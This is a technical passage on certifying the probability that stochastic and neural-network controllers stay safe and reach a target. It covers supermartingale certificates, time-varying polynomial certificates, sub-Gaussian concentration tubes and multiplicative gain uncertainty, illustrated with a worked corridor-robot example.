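An action has far fewer dimensions than the network's weights, so one remedy is to partition the actions instead of the weights. This requires the distribution of actions that the random weights produce in each state. For the random gain in the corridor, this distribution is known exactly. It is Gaussian with mean $-0.5x$ and variance $0.09 + 0.01x^2$. The action is also exactly Gaussian for any network in which only the last layer is random, provided that layer is linear and its weights are Gaussian. With random weights in earlier layers, the action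 distribution usually has no formula, and the analyst needs proven bounds on the probability of each action cell. Sampling the network only estimates these probabilities, so a certificate built on the samples holds only with some statistical confidence.

The other remedy treats the weights as unknown parameters and requires the fourth condition for every value in a set $\Theta$:

$$\int\!\!\int V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\;\mu(dw)\;\pi_\theta(du \mid x) \;\le\; V(x) - \varepsilon \qquad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

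If the gain can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected next value of $x^2$ is at most $0.49x^2 + 0.25$. This is less than $x^2$ when $|x|$ exceeds about 0.70, instead of 0.58. With a target that extends to $|x| = 0.71$, the probability of success is again at least 0.556 for every gain in the range. The Gaussian gain lies in this range with probability 0.954, so a controller that draws it once per run succeeds with probability at least $0.954 \times 0.556 = 0.53$.

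If the controller draws a new gain at every step, averaging over the gain gives a much better bound, because the factor 0.954 would otherwise apply at each step. If the controller keeps the same gain, a parametric certificate $V(x,\theta)$ can improve on a single $V$. It gives each weight setting its own bound $p(\theta)$, and the controller's bound is the average of these.

### Logarithmic certificates

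High probabilities are hard to certify with an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale. For $p = 0.999999$, $V$ has to climb from at most 1 in the starting region to at least a million in the unsafe set. Such a steep function needs an extremely fine grid. Badings and colleagues train a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead, so the required climb is only $\ln(10^6) \approx 13.8$. The fourth condition becomes

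$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp V(x')\big] \le V(x) - \varepsilon.$$

In one of their examples, the logarithmic form allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants by weighting each neuron according to its effect on later layers.

The table compares their method with their own implementation of the older one. Each entry is the highest probability a method certified for at least eight of ten random seeds, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. The times are averages for the new method.

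| Benchmark | State variables | Older method | Logarithmic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear system | 2 | 99.9% | 99.9999% (42 s) |
| linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| pendulum | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| collision avoidance | 2 | 80% | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| triple integrator | 3 | none at 90% or above | 99.9999% (454 s) |
| planar robot | 3 | none | 99.99% (400 s) |

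With four state variables, a drone benchmark reached 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only for five of ten seeds.

None of these figures covers a controller that samples its actions. Badings and colleagues assume a deterministic, memoryless policy that is continuous in the state. Several of the training algorithms they use, such as PPO and SAC, produce stochastic policies, but the certificate applies to a version that returns one action per state. The expectation in the logarithmic condition could also include action noise, but this would require more noise cells.

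The certified policy may also differ from the trained one, because the procedure adjusts the policy while it searches for a certificate. Žikelić and colleagues kept three briefly trained policies fixed, and their search found no certificate for any of them. When it could adjust the policies, it certified one at 96.7% and another at 80.9%, but still failed on the third, a pendulum policy.

### Certificates that change with time

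The certificates of Mazouz and colleagues, from 2026, come directly from the backward recursion. A function $R_k$ describes the situation with $k$ steps left. It must be at most 1 in the target and at most 0 in the unsafe set. With no steps left, it must be at most 0 everywhere outside the target. In the remaining states, for $k \ge 1$,

$$R_k(x) \le \mathbb{E}\big[R_{k-1}(x')\big].$$

By induction, $R_k$ never exceeds the true reach-avoid probability with $k$ steps left. The full theorem allows small violations of these conditions and subtracts them from the final bound. Polynomials need this slack because Mazouz and colleagues also require $R_k$ to be non-negative, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere.

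They find the polynomials by sum-of-squares optimization, which proves that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Their theorem assumes a deterministic controller, but polynomials make it easy to combine sources of randomness. If the plant and the controller are polynomial in the state and in all the noises, the expected value of $R_{k-1}$ depends on the noises only through moments such as $\mathbb{E}[e^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[w^4]$. Action noise then adds only a few known moments to the calculation and requires no extra cells. A random gain works the same way, and Gaussian noise needs no truncation. A neural network controller would first need a polynomial approximation with a proven error bound.

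The corridor shows what the dependence on time is worth. Since the robot only has to stay inside, it is simpler to bound the probability of failure from above. With $k$ steps left, this probability is at most

$$F_k(x) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^k\left(1 - \tfrac{x^2}{2.25}\right),$$

because $F_k$ is at least 1 outside the corridor and at least $\mathbb{E}[F_{k-1}(x')]$ inside it. The robot therefore stays inside for $N$ steps from the centre with probability at least $(8/9)^N$. With a single function $x^2/2.25$ for all steps, the bound is only $1 - N/9$, since the expected value can rise by $1/9$ at each step. The same construction works for $x^4$, with 0.955 in place of $8/9$.

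| Steps | One $x^2$ | Changing $x^2$ | One $x^4$ | Changing $x^4$ | Six cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.977 |
| 5 | 0.444 | 0.555 | 0.778 | 0.794 | 0.921 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.308 | 0.556 | 0.631 | 0.833 |

Letting the function change over time helps more as the horizon grows, but in this example a higher degree helps more. Even the best of these certificates gives a bound well below that of the six-cell abstraction, which takes little computation for a system with one variable. Certificates become more attractive as the number of variables rises. In the worst case, letting the function change over time multiplies the computation needed for the optimization by $(N+1)^3$, or 1,331 for ten steps. Mazouz and colleagues find that low-degree polynomials that change with time often give a good balance between computation and tightness.

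### Conditions that Gaussian noise can satisfy

*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) explains that infinite-horizon certificates differ in how well they handle unbounded noise. One approach uses a function whose expected value never rises anywhere in the safe set and a second function that falls steadily until the plant reaches the target. The first function bounds the probability that the plant stays safe forever, even after reaching the target. With Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, that probability is zero, so this approach certifies nothing in the corridor, even though the robot reaches its target safely from $x=1$ with probability 0.96.

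Another approach uses a single function $v$ that is at least $p$ in the starting states, at most 1 in the target and at most 0 in the unsafe set. In all other states it must satisfy

$$v(x) \le \mathbb{E}[v(x')].$$

This proves a reach-avoid probability of at least $p$ if the plant has zero probability of staying forever in safe states outside the target. Under that assumption, the condition is also necessary. If the true reach-avoid probability is at least $p$ from every permitted start, then that probability, as a function of the state, is a suitable $v$.

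In the corridor, Gaussian noise from either the controller or the plant guarantees the assumption, because the robot then eventually leaves with probability 1. This unbounded noise therefore makes the one-function approach exact, even though it ruins the two-function approach. This also suggests a way to find certificates for controllers with several sources of randomness. An engineer can simulate the complete system, fit $v$ to the observed success rates, and then verify the one-step inequality. A poor fit may fail verification or give a low bound, but it can't produce a false guarantee.

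The time-invariant certificate of Mazouz and colleagues has almost the same inequalities, but its printed conditions require neither a strict decrease nor an eventual exit, so its bound can be wrong. For example, suppose a robot never moves, and $v$ is 1 at its starting position and falls continuously to 0 at the unsafe set. Every inequality holds and the certified probability is 1, yet the robot never reaches its target. Gaussian noise in a bounded safe set prevents this error for an infinite horizon, but not for a finite one, because the robot may still be on its way when time runs out. The time-varying certificates avoid the error because they treat being outside the target with no steps left as a failure.

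## Bounds from concentration inequalities

Concentration inequalities bound how far a random quantity is likely to stray from its expected value. They don't require a search for a certificate function, which can fail. They need only a few numbers, mainly the size of the noise and how quickly disturbances decay in the closed loop.

### Variance proxies

A random number $X$ with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy $\sigma^2$ if

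$$\mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda X)] \le \exp(\lambda^2\sigma^2/2) \quad \text{for every real } \lambda.$$

For a Gaussian, the two sides are equal when $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The exponential gives large values of $X$ a huge weight, so the condition rules out tails heavier than a Gaussian's. Markov's inequality turns it into a bound on those tails:

$$\Pr[\,|X| \ge a\,] \le 2\exp\!\big(-a^2/(2\sigma^2)\big).$$

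A random vector is sub-Gaussian if its component in every direction is sub-Gaussian. The variance proxy is never smaller than the variance. Any zero-mean noise that stays between $-b$ and $b$ has a proxy of at most $b^2$, so the method also covers bounded noise.

If $e$ and $w$ are independent, the expectation of $\exp(\lambda e)\exp(\lambda w)$ is the product of the two expectations, and the proxies add. In the corridor this gives $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$. Without independence, Hölder's inequality gives, for any $p, q > 1$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$,

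$$\mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda(e+w))] \le \mathbb{E}[\exp(p\lambda e)]^{1/p}\;\mathbb{E}[\exp(q\lambda w)]^{1/q} \le \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\big(p\,\sigma_e^2 + q\,\sigma_w^2\big)\Big).$$

The best choice of $p$ and $q$ makes the last bracket equal to $(\sigma_e + \sigma_w)^2$. So without independence the standard-deviation proxies add, and the corridor's variance proxy rises to $0.7^2 = 0.49$. The choice $p = q = 2$, which gives the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, is simpler but doubles the sum of the variance proxies, giving 0.50.

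For one step from the centre, the tail bound guarantees safety with probability 0.978 if the noises are independent and 0.80 if nothing is known about their dependence. Using the exact distributions gave 0.9973 and 0.9365, respectively. The tail bound's guarantees are weaker because it must hold for every noise distribution with the same proxies, not just Gaussians.

### A tube around the noise-free run

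Liu and colleagues use proxies to bound whole runs of a nonlinear system. Their discrete-time model is

$$X_{t+1} = f(X_t, d_t, t) + w_t,$$

where $d_t$ is a bounded disturbance with no assumed probabilities and $w_t$ is sub-Gaussian noise. Alongside each noisy run $X_t$ they consider a noise-free run $x_t$, which has the same starting state and the same $d_t$ but no $w_t$. The method then has three steps:

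1. Find radii $r_t$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance between $X_t$ and $x_t$ is at most $r_t$ at every step up to $T$. These radii form a tube around the noise-free run.
2. Shrink the safe set by $r_t$ on all sides.
3. Check that the noise-free run stays in the shrunken set for every permitted start and every sequence $d_t$.

The noisy system is then safe for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. The last step involves no randomness, so any method for deterministic systems works.

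If the loop is contractive, the simplest radius is

$$r_t = \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1-L^{2t}}{1-L^2}}\;\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 n + \varepsilon_2 \log\frac{T}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance proxy of $w_t$, $n$ is the number of state variables, and $L < 1$ is the contraction factor from before (a Lipschitz constant of $f$ in the state). The constants are $\varepsilon_1 = \log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon^2}/\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 2/\varepsilon^2$, for any choice of $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. With one state variable, the sharper values $\varepsilon_1 = 2\log 2$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 2$ also work.

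The proof has to deal with the fact that, in a nonlinear system, the average of the noisy runs usually differs from the noise-free run. The deviation $X_t - x_t$ then doesn't have mean zero, so it can't be sub-Gaussian in the sense above. Liu and colleagues therefore average the exponential over all directions $\ell$ of length 1:

$$\Phi_\lambda(v) = \mathbb{E}_\ell\big[\exp(\lambda\langle \ell, v\rangle)\big].$$

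This function depends only on the length of $v$ and grows with it. The noise multiplies its expected value by at most $\exp(\lambda^2\sigma^2/2)$ per step, while the dynamics shrink $v$ by the factor $L$. Repeating this for $t$ steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi_\lambda(X_t - x_t)\big] \le \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}\big(1 + L^2 + \dots + L^{2(t-1)}\big)\Big),$$

and Markov's inequality then gives the radius. The argument needs the bound on $w_t$ to hold given the past, and $d_t$ must not depend on the $w_t$ of the same step.

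### The cost of covering a whole run

The earlier formula for a single step has $\log(1/\delta)$ in the last factor. A bound that covers all $T$ steps divides the permitted failure probability among them, which changes this term to $\log(T/\delta)$. With one state variable and $\delta = 0.0001$, a tube that covers 1,000 steps is only about 30% wider than a bound for one late step.

When $L \ge 1$, a different proof removes $T$ from the logarithm:

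$$r_t = L^t\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{1-L^{-2T}}{1-L^{-2}}}\;\sqrt{\varepsilon_1 n + \varepsilon_2 \log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where the fraction equals $T$ if $L = 1$. In that case the radius is the same as the bound for the last step alone, so covering the earlier steps costs nothing at the end of the run. A loop with $L = 1$ doesn't correct its deviations, so a run that strays far at any time is likely to be far away at the end as well. A contractive loop forgets its deviations, which makes each late step a new opportunity to fail. For contractive loops, Liu and colleagues also combine the two approaches by dividing the run into blocks. In their example with $L = 0.9999$ the best block length was 19 steps, but with $L = 0.99$ it was a single step, which is essentially the simple formula.

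In the corridor, a noise-free run that starts at the centre stays there, so the tube only has to fit between the walls. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $L = 0.5$, it guarantees safety with probability 0.978 for one step, 0.805 for three and 0.316 for ten. Adding exact Gaussian tail probabilities gives 0.997, 0.981 and 0.916. The two methods give similar results at higher confidence. Guaranteeing 99.99% safety over 100 steps requires walls 3.11 m from the centre with the tube and 2.82 m with the exact tails. The tube is therefore more useful for systems that are already very safe.

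### Reported experiments

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used a model predictive controller, which replans at every step, to keep apart three masses joined by springs and nonlinear dampers. The system has six state variables. With an earlier radius based on Markov's inequality for the squared distance, the planner found no feasible plan for $\delta$ below 0.04. That radius grows like $\sqrt{1/\delta}$, whereas the new one grows like $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$. With the new radius, the planner worked at $\delta = 0.002$, and all 3,000 simulated runs satisfied the constraints. A true failure rate of 0.002 would have produced about six failures, so the actual rate is probably lower.

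(The value $\varepsilon = 1/16$ stated for these experiments doesn't fit the printed formula, where it makes $\varepsilon_2$ equal to 512 and the tube many times wider than necessary. It does suit the constants in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, where a small $\varepsilon$ is a good choice, so the experiments probably used those.)

In another experiment, a wheeled robot drives around obstacles with both kinds of disturbance, a bounded one on its turning rate and random noise on its position and heading. A continuous-time version of the theorem certified 99.9% safety, and none of 5,000 simulated runs hit an obstacle. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* had certified a similar robot in discrete time at 99.99%, with no collisions in 20,000 runs. Even a robot failing at the permitted rate would be expected to collide only twice in that many runs, so the lack of collisions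 is weak evidence of how tight the bound is.

The guarantee also depends on a correct value of $L$. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* estimates $L$ from simulations for a fixed-wing drone in bounded wind and Gaussian noise. All 2,000 simulated flights stayed within the computed region, but the guarantee may not hold if that estimate is wrong.

### Two places for the action noise

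The model has a bounded term, $d_t$, and a random term, $w_t$. Plant noise with a known variance proxy belongs in $w_t$. Action noise can go in either term.

In the bounded case, the analyst needs only a range for $e$. Unless the deployed controller enforces that range, the probability that $e$ ever leaves it counts towards $\delta$.

To put action noise in the random slot, suppose the plant is $x' = f(x,u) + w$ and the controller samples $u = m(x) + e$, where $m(x)$ is its mean action. The loop with the mean action, $F(x) = f(x, m(x))$, becomes the noise-free system, and everything else becomes noise:

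$$x' = F(x) + \big[f(x, m(x)+e) - f(x, m(x)) + w\big].$$

The theorem then requires three things.

The bracket must have mean zero in every state. This holds if the plant is linear in the action and both noises have mean zero, but a nonlinear plant can shift the mean. For example, if a robot drives one metre in a sampled direction and its heading has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians, its average forward progress is only 0.956 m. The analyst can restore the zero mean by using the average next state as $F(x)$, but then has to find a Lipschitz constant for that function.

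A single variance proxy must be valid in every state, so if the policy's spread varies with the state, the proxy has to cover the largest spread.

Finally, $F$ needs a Lipschitz bound that includes the controller's feedback. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) instead computes one command from the noisy state and applies it to both the noisy and the noise-free run. The command then cancels in the comparison, so the correct Lipschitz constant is that of the plant alone. In the corridor that constant is 1, because the plant without feedback never corrects an offset, and the tube for 99.99% over 100 steps would extend 17.8 m on each side. A random policy in the random slot acts on each run's own state, which lowers the constant to 0.5.

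The table shows how far the walls must be from the centre for 99.99% safety over 100 steps. In the last row, half of the permitted failure probability covers the chance that $e$ falls outside its range. The last column is for a controller that removes only a tenth of the offset at each step.

| Treatment of the action noise | Wall distance, $L = 0.5$ | Wall distance, $L = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| random, independent of $w$ | 3.11 m | 6.18 m |
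| random, any dependence on $w$ within a step | 4.35 m | 8.65 m |
| bounded | 5.86 m | 21.6 m |

Using the bounded slot loosens the bound the most because a constant push builds up more than random noise, especially in a slow loop. Even an analyst who doubts that $e$ and $w$ are independent gets a tighter bound with the random slot, provided the noise at each step has the same mean and variance proxy regardless of what happened before.

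The result changes if the controller limits $e$ to a small range. With a limit of 0.35 m and $L = 0.5$, the bounded slot needs a wall distance of 3.19 m, only 0.08 m more than for independent noise, and the guarantee no longer depends on the random number generator.

### Reaching a target

A tube proves safety directly, but proving that the system reaches a target also requires the noise-free run to stay in the shrunken safe set until it arrives at a point where the whole tube fits inside the target. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* proves this in continuous time for a broad class of tasks, including "eventually reach A" and "stay in B until reaching A". A four-legged robot using the method completed its task in all 50 trials, though 50 trials are too few to test a probability such as 99.99%.

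The condition can be far too strict for small targets. In the earlier corridor task, the robot starts 1 m from the centre and must reach the strip within 0.6 m of it. The tube never fits inside this strip at any useful confidence, so the method gives no useful guarantee, even though the robot succeeds with probability about 0.96. This happens because the method requires a single step at which nearly all runs are inside the strip, but different runs enter it at different steps.

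### Random gains

The random term can also include weight uncertainty, but a single variance proxy for all states describes it poorly. With the random gain from earlier, the variance of one step is $0.25 + 0.01x^2$, which grows without limit as $x$ moves away from zero. The analyst can use the variance at the wall for every state, since a run that goes past the wall has already failed, but this raises the required wall distance from 3.11 m to 3.97 m.

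Moussa, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise*, let the uncertainty scale with the state. Their model is

$$x_{k+1} = A(\xi_k)\,x_k + w_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is a random vector with bounded support (its set of possible values), $A(\xi_k)$ is the resulting matrix, and $w_k$ is sub-Gaussian. They assume that $x_k$, $\xi_k$ and $w_k$ are mutually independent at every step.

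A linear controller with randomly drawn gains fits this model. Suppose the plant is $x' = Fx + Bu + w$, with fixed matrices $F$ and $B$, and the controller returns $u = -Gx + e$ with a random gain matrix $G$. Then

$$x' = (F - BG)\,x + (Be + w),$$

so $A(\xi_k)$ is $F - BG$ and the additive noise is $Be + w$. The controller must draw $G$ afresh at each step, independently of both noises, and must limit it to a bounded range. Gaussian gains therefore need truncation. A neural network with random weights doesn't fit unless its output is linear in the state.

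The method tracks the mean $\mu_k$ of the state and a matrix $\Sigma_k$, which gives the variance proxy $h^\top\Sigma_k h$ in each direction $h$. Moussa and colleagues derive two update rules. One takes the worst case over the support of the matrix:

$$\Sigma_{k+1} = \bar\Sigma_k + a_k\,\mathrm{cov}\big(A(\xi_k)\mu_k\big) + \Sigma_w, \qquad A(\xi)\,\Sigma_k\,A(\xi)^\top \preceq \bar\Sigma_k \;\text{ for every possible } \xi.$$

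The sign $\preceq$ means that the left side is no larger in any direction. The matrix $\bar\Sigma_k$ accounts for the worst way a random matrix can stretch the existing deviation. The next term accounts for the effect of the random matrix on the mean, where $a_k$ converts a covariance into a proxy. The matrix $\Sigma_w$ is the proxy of the additive noise.

The other rule takes an expectation over the matrix:

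$$\Sigma_{k+1} = \rho_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(\xi_k)\,\Sigma_k\,A(\xi_k)^\top\big] + 2a_k\,\mathrm{cov}\big(A(\xi_k)\mu_k\big) + \Sigma_w.$$

The factor 2 comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, used here because the same random matrix acts on the mean and the deviation, which makes their errors dependent. Using an average requires the correction factor $\rho_k \ge 1$.

### Why the average needs heavier tails

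A Gaussian deviation multiplied by a random gain has heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same variance, because the largest deviations come mostly from the gains of largest magnitude. Suppose the state is a single Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance $v$, and the gain $A$ is independent of it. The exponential moment after multiplication is $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda^2A^2v/2)]$. For small $\lambda$, this is close to the exponential moment of a Gaussian with variance $\mathbb{E}[A^2]v$, but for large $\lambda$ the largest possible $A^2$ dominates. A sub-Gaussian variance proxy has to work for every $\lambda$, so it can't be smaller than $v$ times the largest possible $A^2$.

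Moussa and colleagues therefore require the inequality only for limited $\lambda$, with $\lambda^\top S_k\lambda \le 1$ for some matrix $S_k$. A random vector that satisfies this weaker condition is sub-exponential, meaning that its tail bound looks Gaussian up to a certain distance and then falls only exponentially. The matrix $S_k$ must still account for the worst case, with $S_{k+1} \succeq A(\xi)S_kA(\xi)^\top$ for every possible $\xi$. A larger $S_k$ brings $\rho_k$ closer to 1 but makes the exponential part of the tail begin at a shorter distance.

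For a failure probability $\delta$ in one direction, with proxy $v = h^\top\Sigma_k h$ and $s = \sqrt{h^\top S_k h}$, the required margins are

$$\sqrt{2v\log(1/\delta)} \;\;\text{(worst case)}, \qquad s\log(1/\delta) + \frac{v}{2s} \;\;\text{(expectation, once } \log(1/\delta) > v/(2s^2)\text{)}.$$

Before that point, the expectation rule uses the same square-root formula as the worst-case rule but with its own proxy, so it is tighter whenever that proxy is smaller. Beyond that point, the expectation rule is tighter only if its proxy is smaller by a factor that grows as $\delta$ shrinks, and for small enough $\delta$ the worst-case rule is always tighter.

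In the corridor, suppose the gain is Gaussian with mean 0.5, truncated at two standard deviations. The table gives the one-sided margins at $\delta = 0.001$ for a robot that starts in the centre, with $S_k$ tuned for the expectation rule.

| Range of the gain | Step | Worst-case rule | Expectation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 10 | 2.6 m | 3.1 m |
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 5.9 m | 5.3 m |
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 18.6 m | 5.3 m |

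With the narrow range of gains, even the worst gain corrects the offset well, so averaging reduces the margin only slightly, and the heavier tail increases it by more. With the wide range, the worst gain is zero. The worst-case rule uses that zero gain at every step, so its margin grows without limit.

Moussa and colleagues found a similar pattern in a system with three state variables, where the worst matrix barely contracts. They compared the margins at $\delta = 0.001$ over 60 steps, with 100,000 simulated runs as a reference. The expectation rule's margin approached a constant. The worst-case margin grew substantially when they minimized the trace of $\Sigma_k$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) at each step, but much more slowly when they used a single number for all directions. Choosing the smallest proxy at each step therefore didn't produce the smallest proxy at later steps.

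At step 9 the worst-case rule was tighter than the expectation rule for $\delta$ below about 0.0045 and looser above it. A bound based only on the exact covariance was much looser at small $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.001$ it requires a margin of 31.6 standard deviations, whereas a sub-Gaussian bound requires 3.7 standard-deviation proxies.

These margins hold for each step separately. To cover a whole run, the analyst has to divide $\delta$ among the steps, as in the tube method.

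### Gains held for a whole run

If the controller draws its gains once and keeps them, the state $x_k$ depends on the gains that will multiply it next. This breaks the assumption that $x_k$ and $\xi_k$ are independent, and the expectation rule can give a false guarantee.

In the example with a gain between 0 and 1, if the robot draws a new gain at each step, the expectation rule guarantees that the probability of being more than 10.1 m to the right of the centre is at most one in a million at any step. If the robot keeps the same gain throughout a run, a gain near zero hardly corrects its offset. After a few thousand steps, the probability of being that far to the right is then about 1.4 in 10,000, more than a hundred times the bound for new draws.

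The tube method avoids this problem if the analyst treats the gain as the bounded variable. With a gain between 0.3 and 0.7, each step multiplies the distance between two runs with the same gain by at most 0.7, so $L = 0.7$. A wall distance of 3.77 m then guarantees 99.99% safety over 100 steps from the centre, whether the controller redraws its gain or keeps it. From any other start, the noise-free path depends on the gain, so the analyst has to check that the path stays in the shrunken corridor for every sequence of gains in the range.
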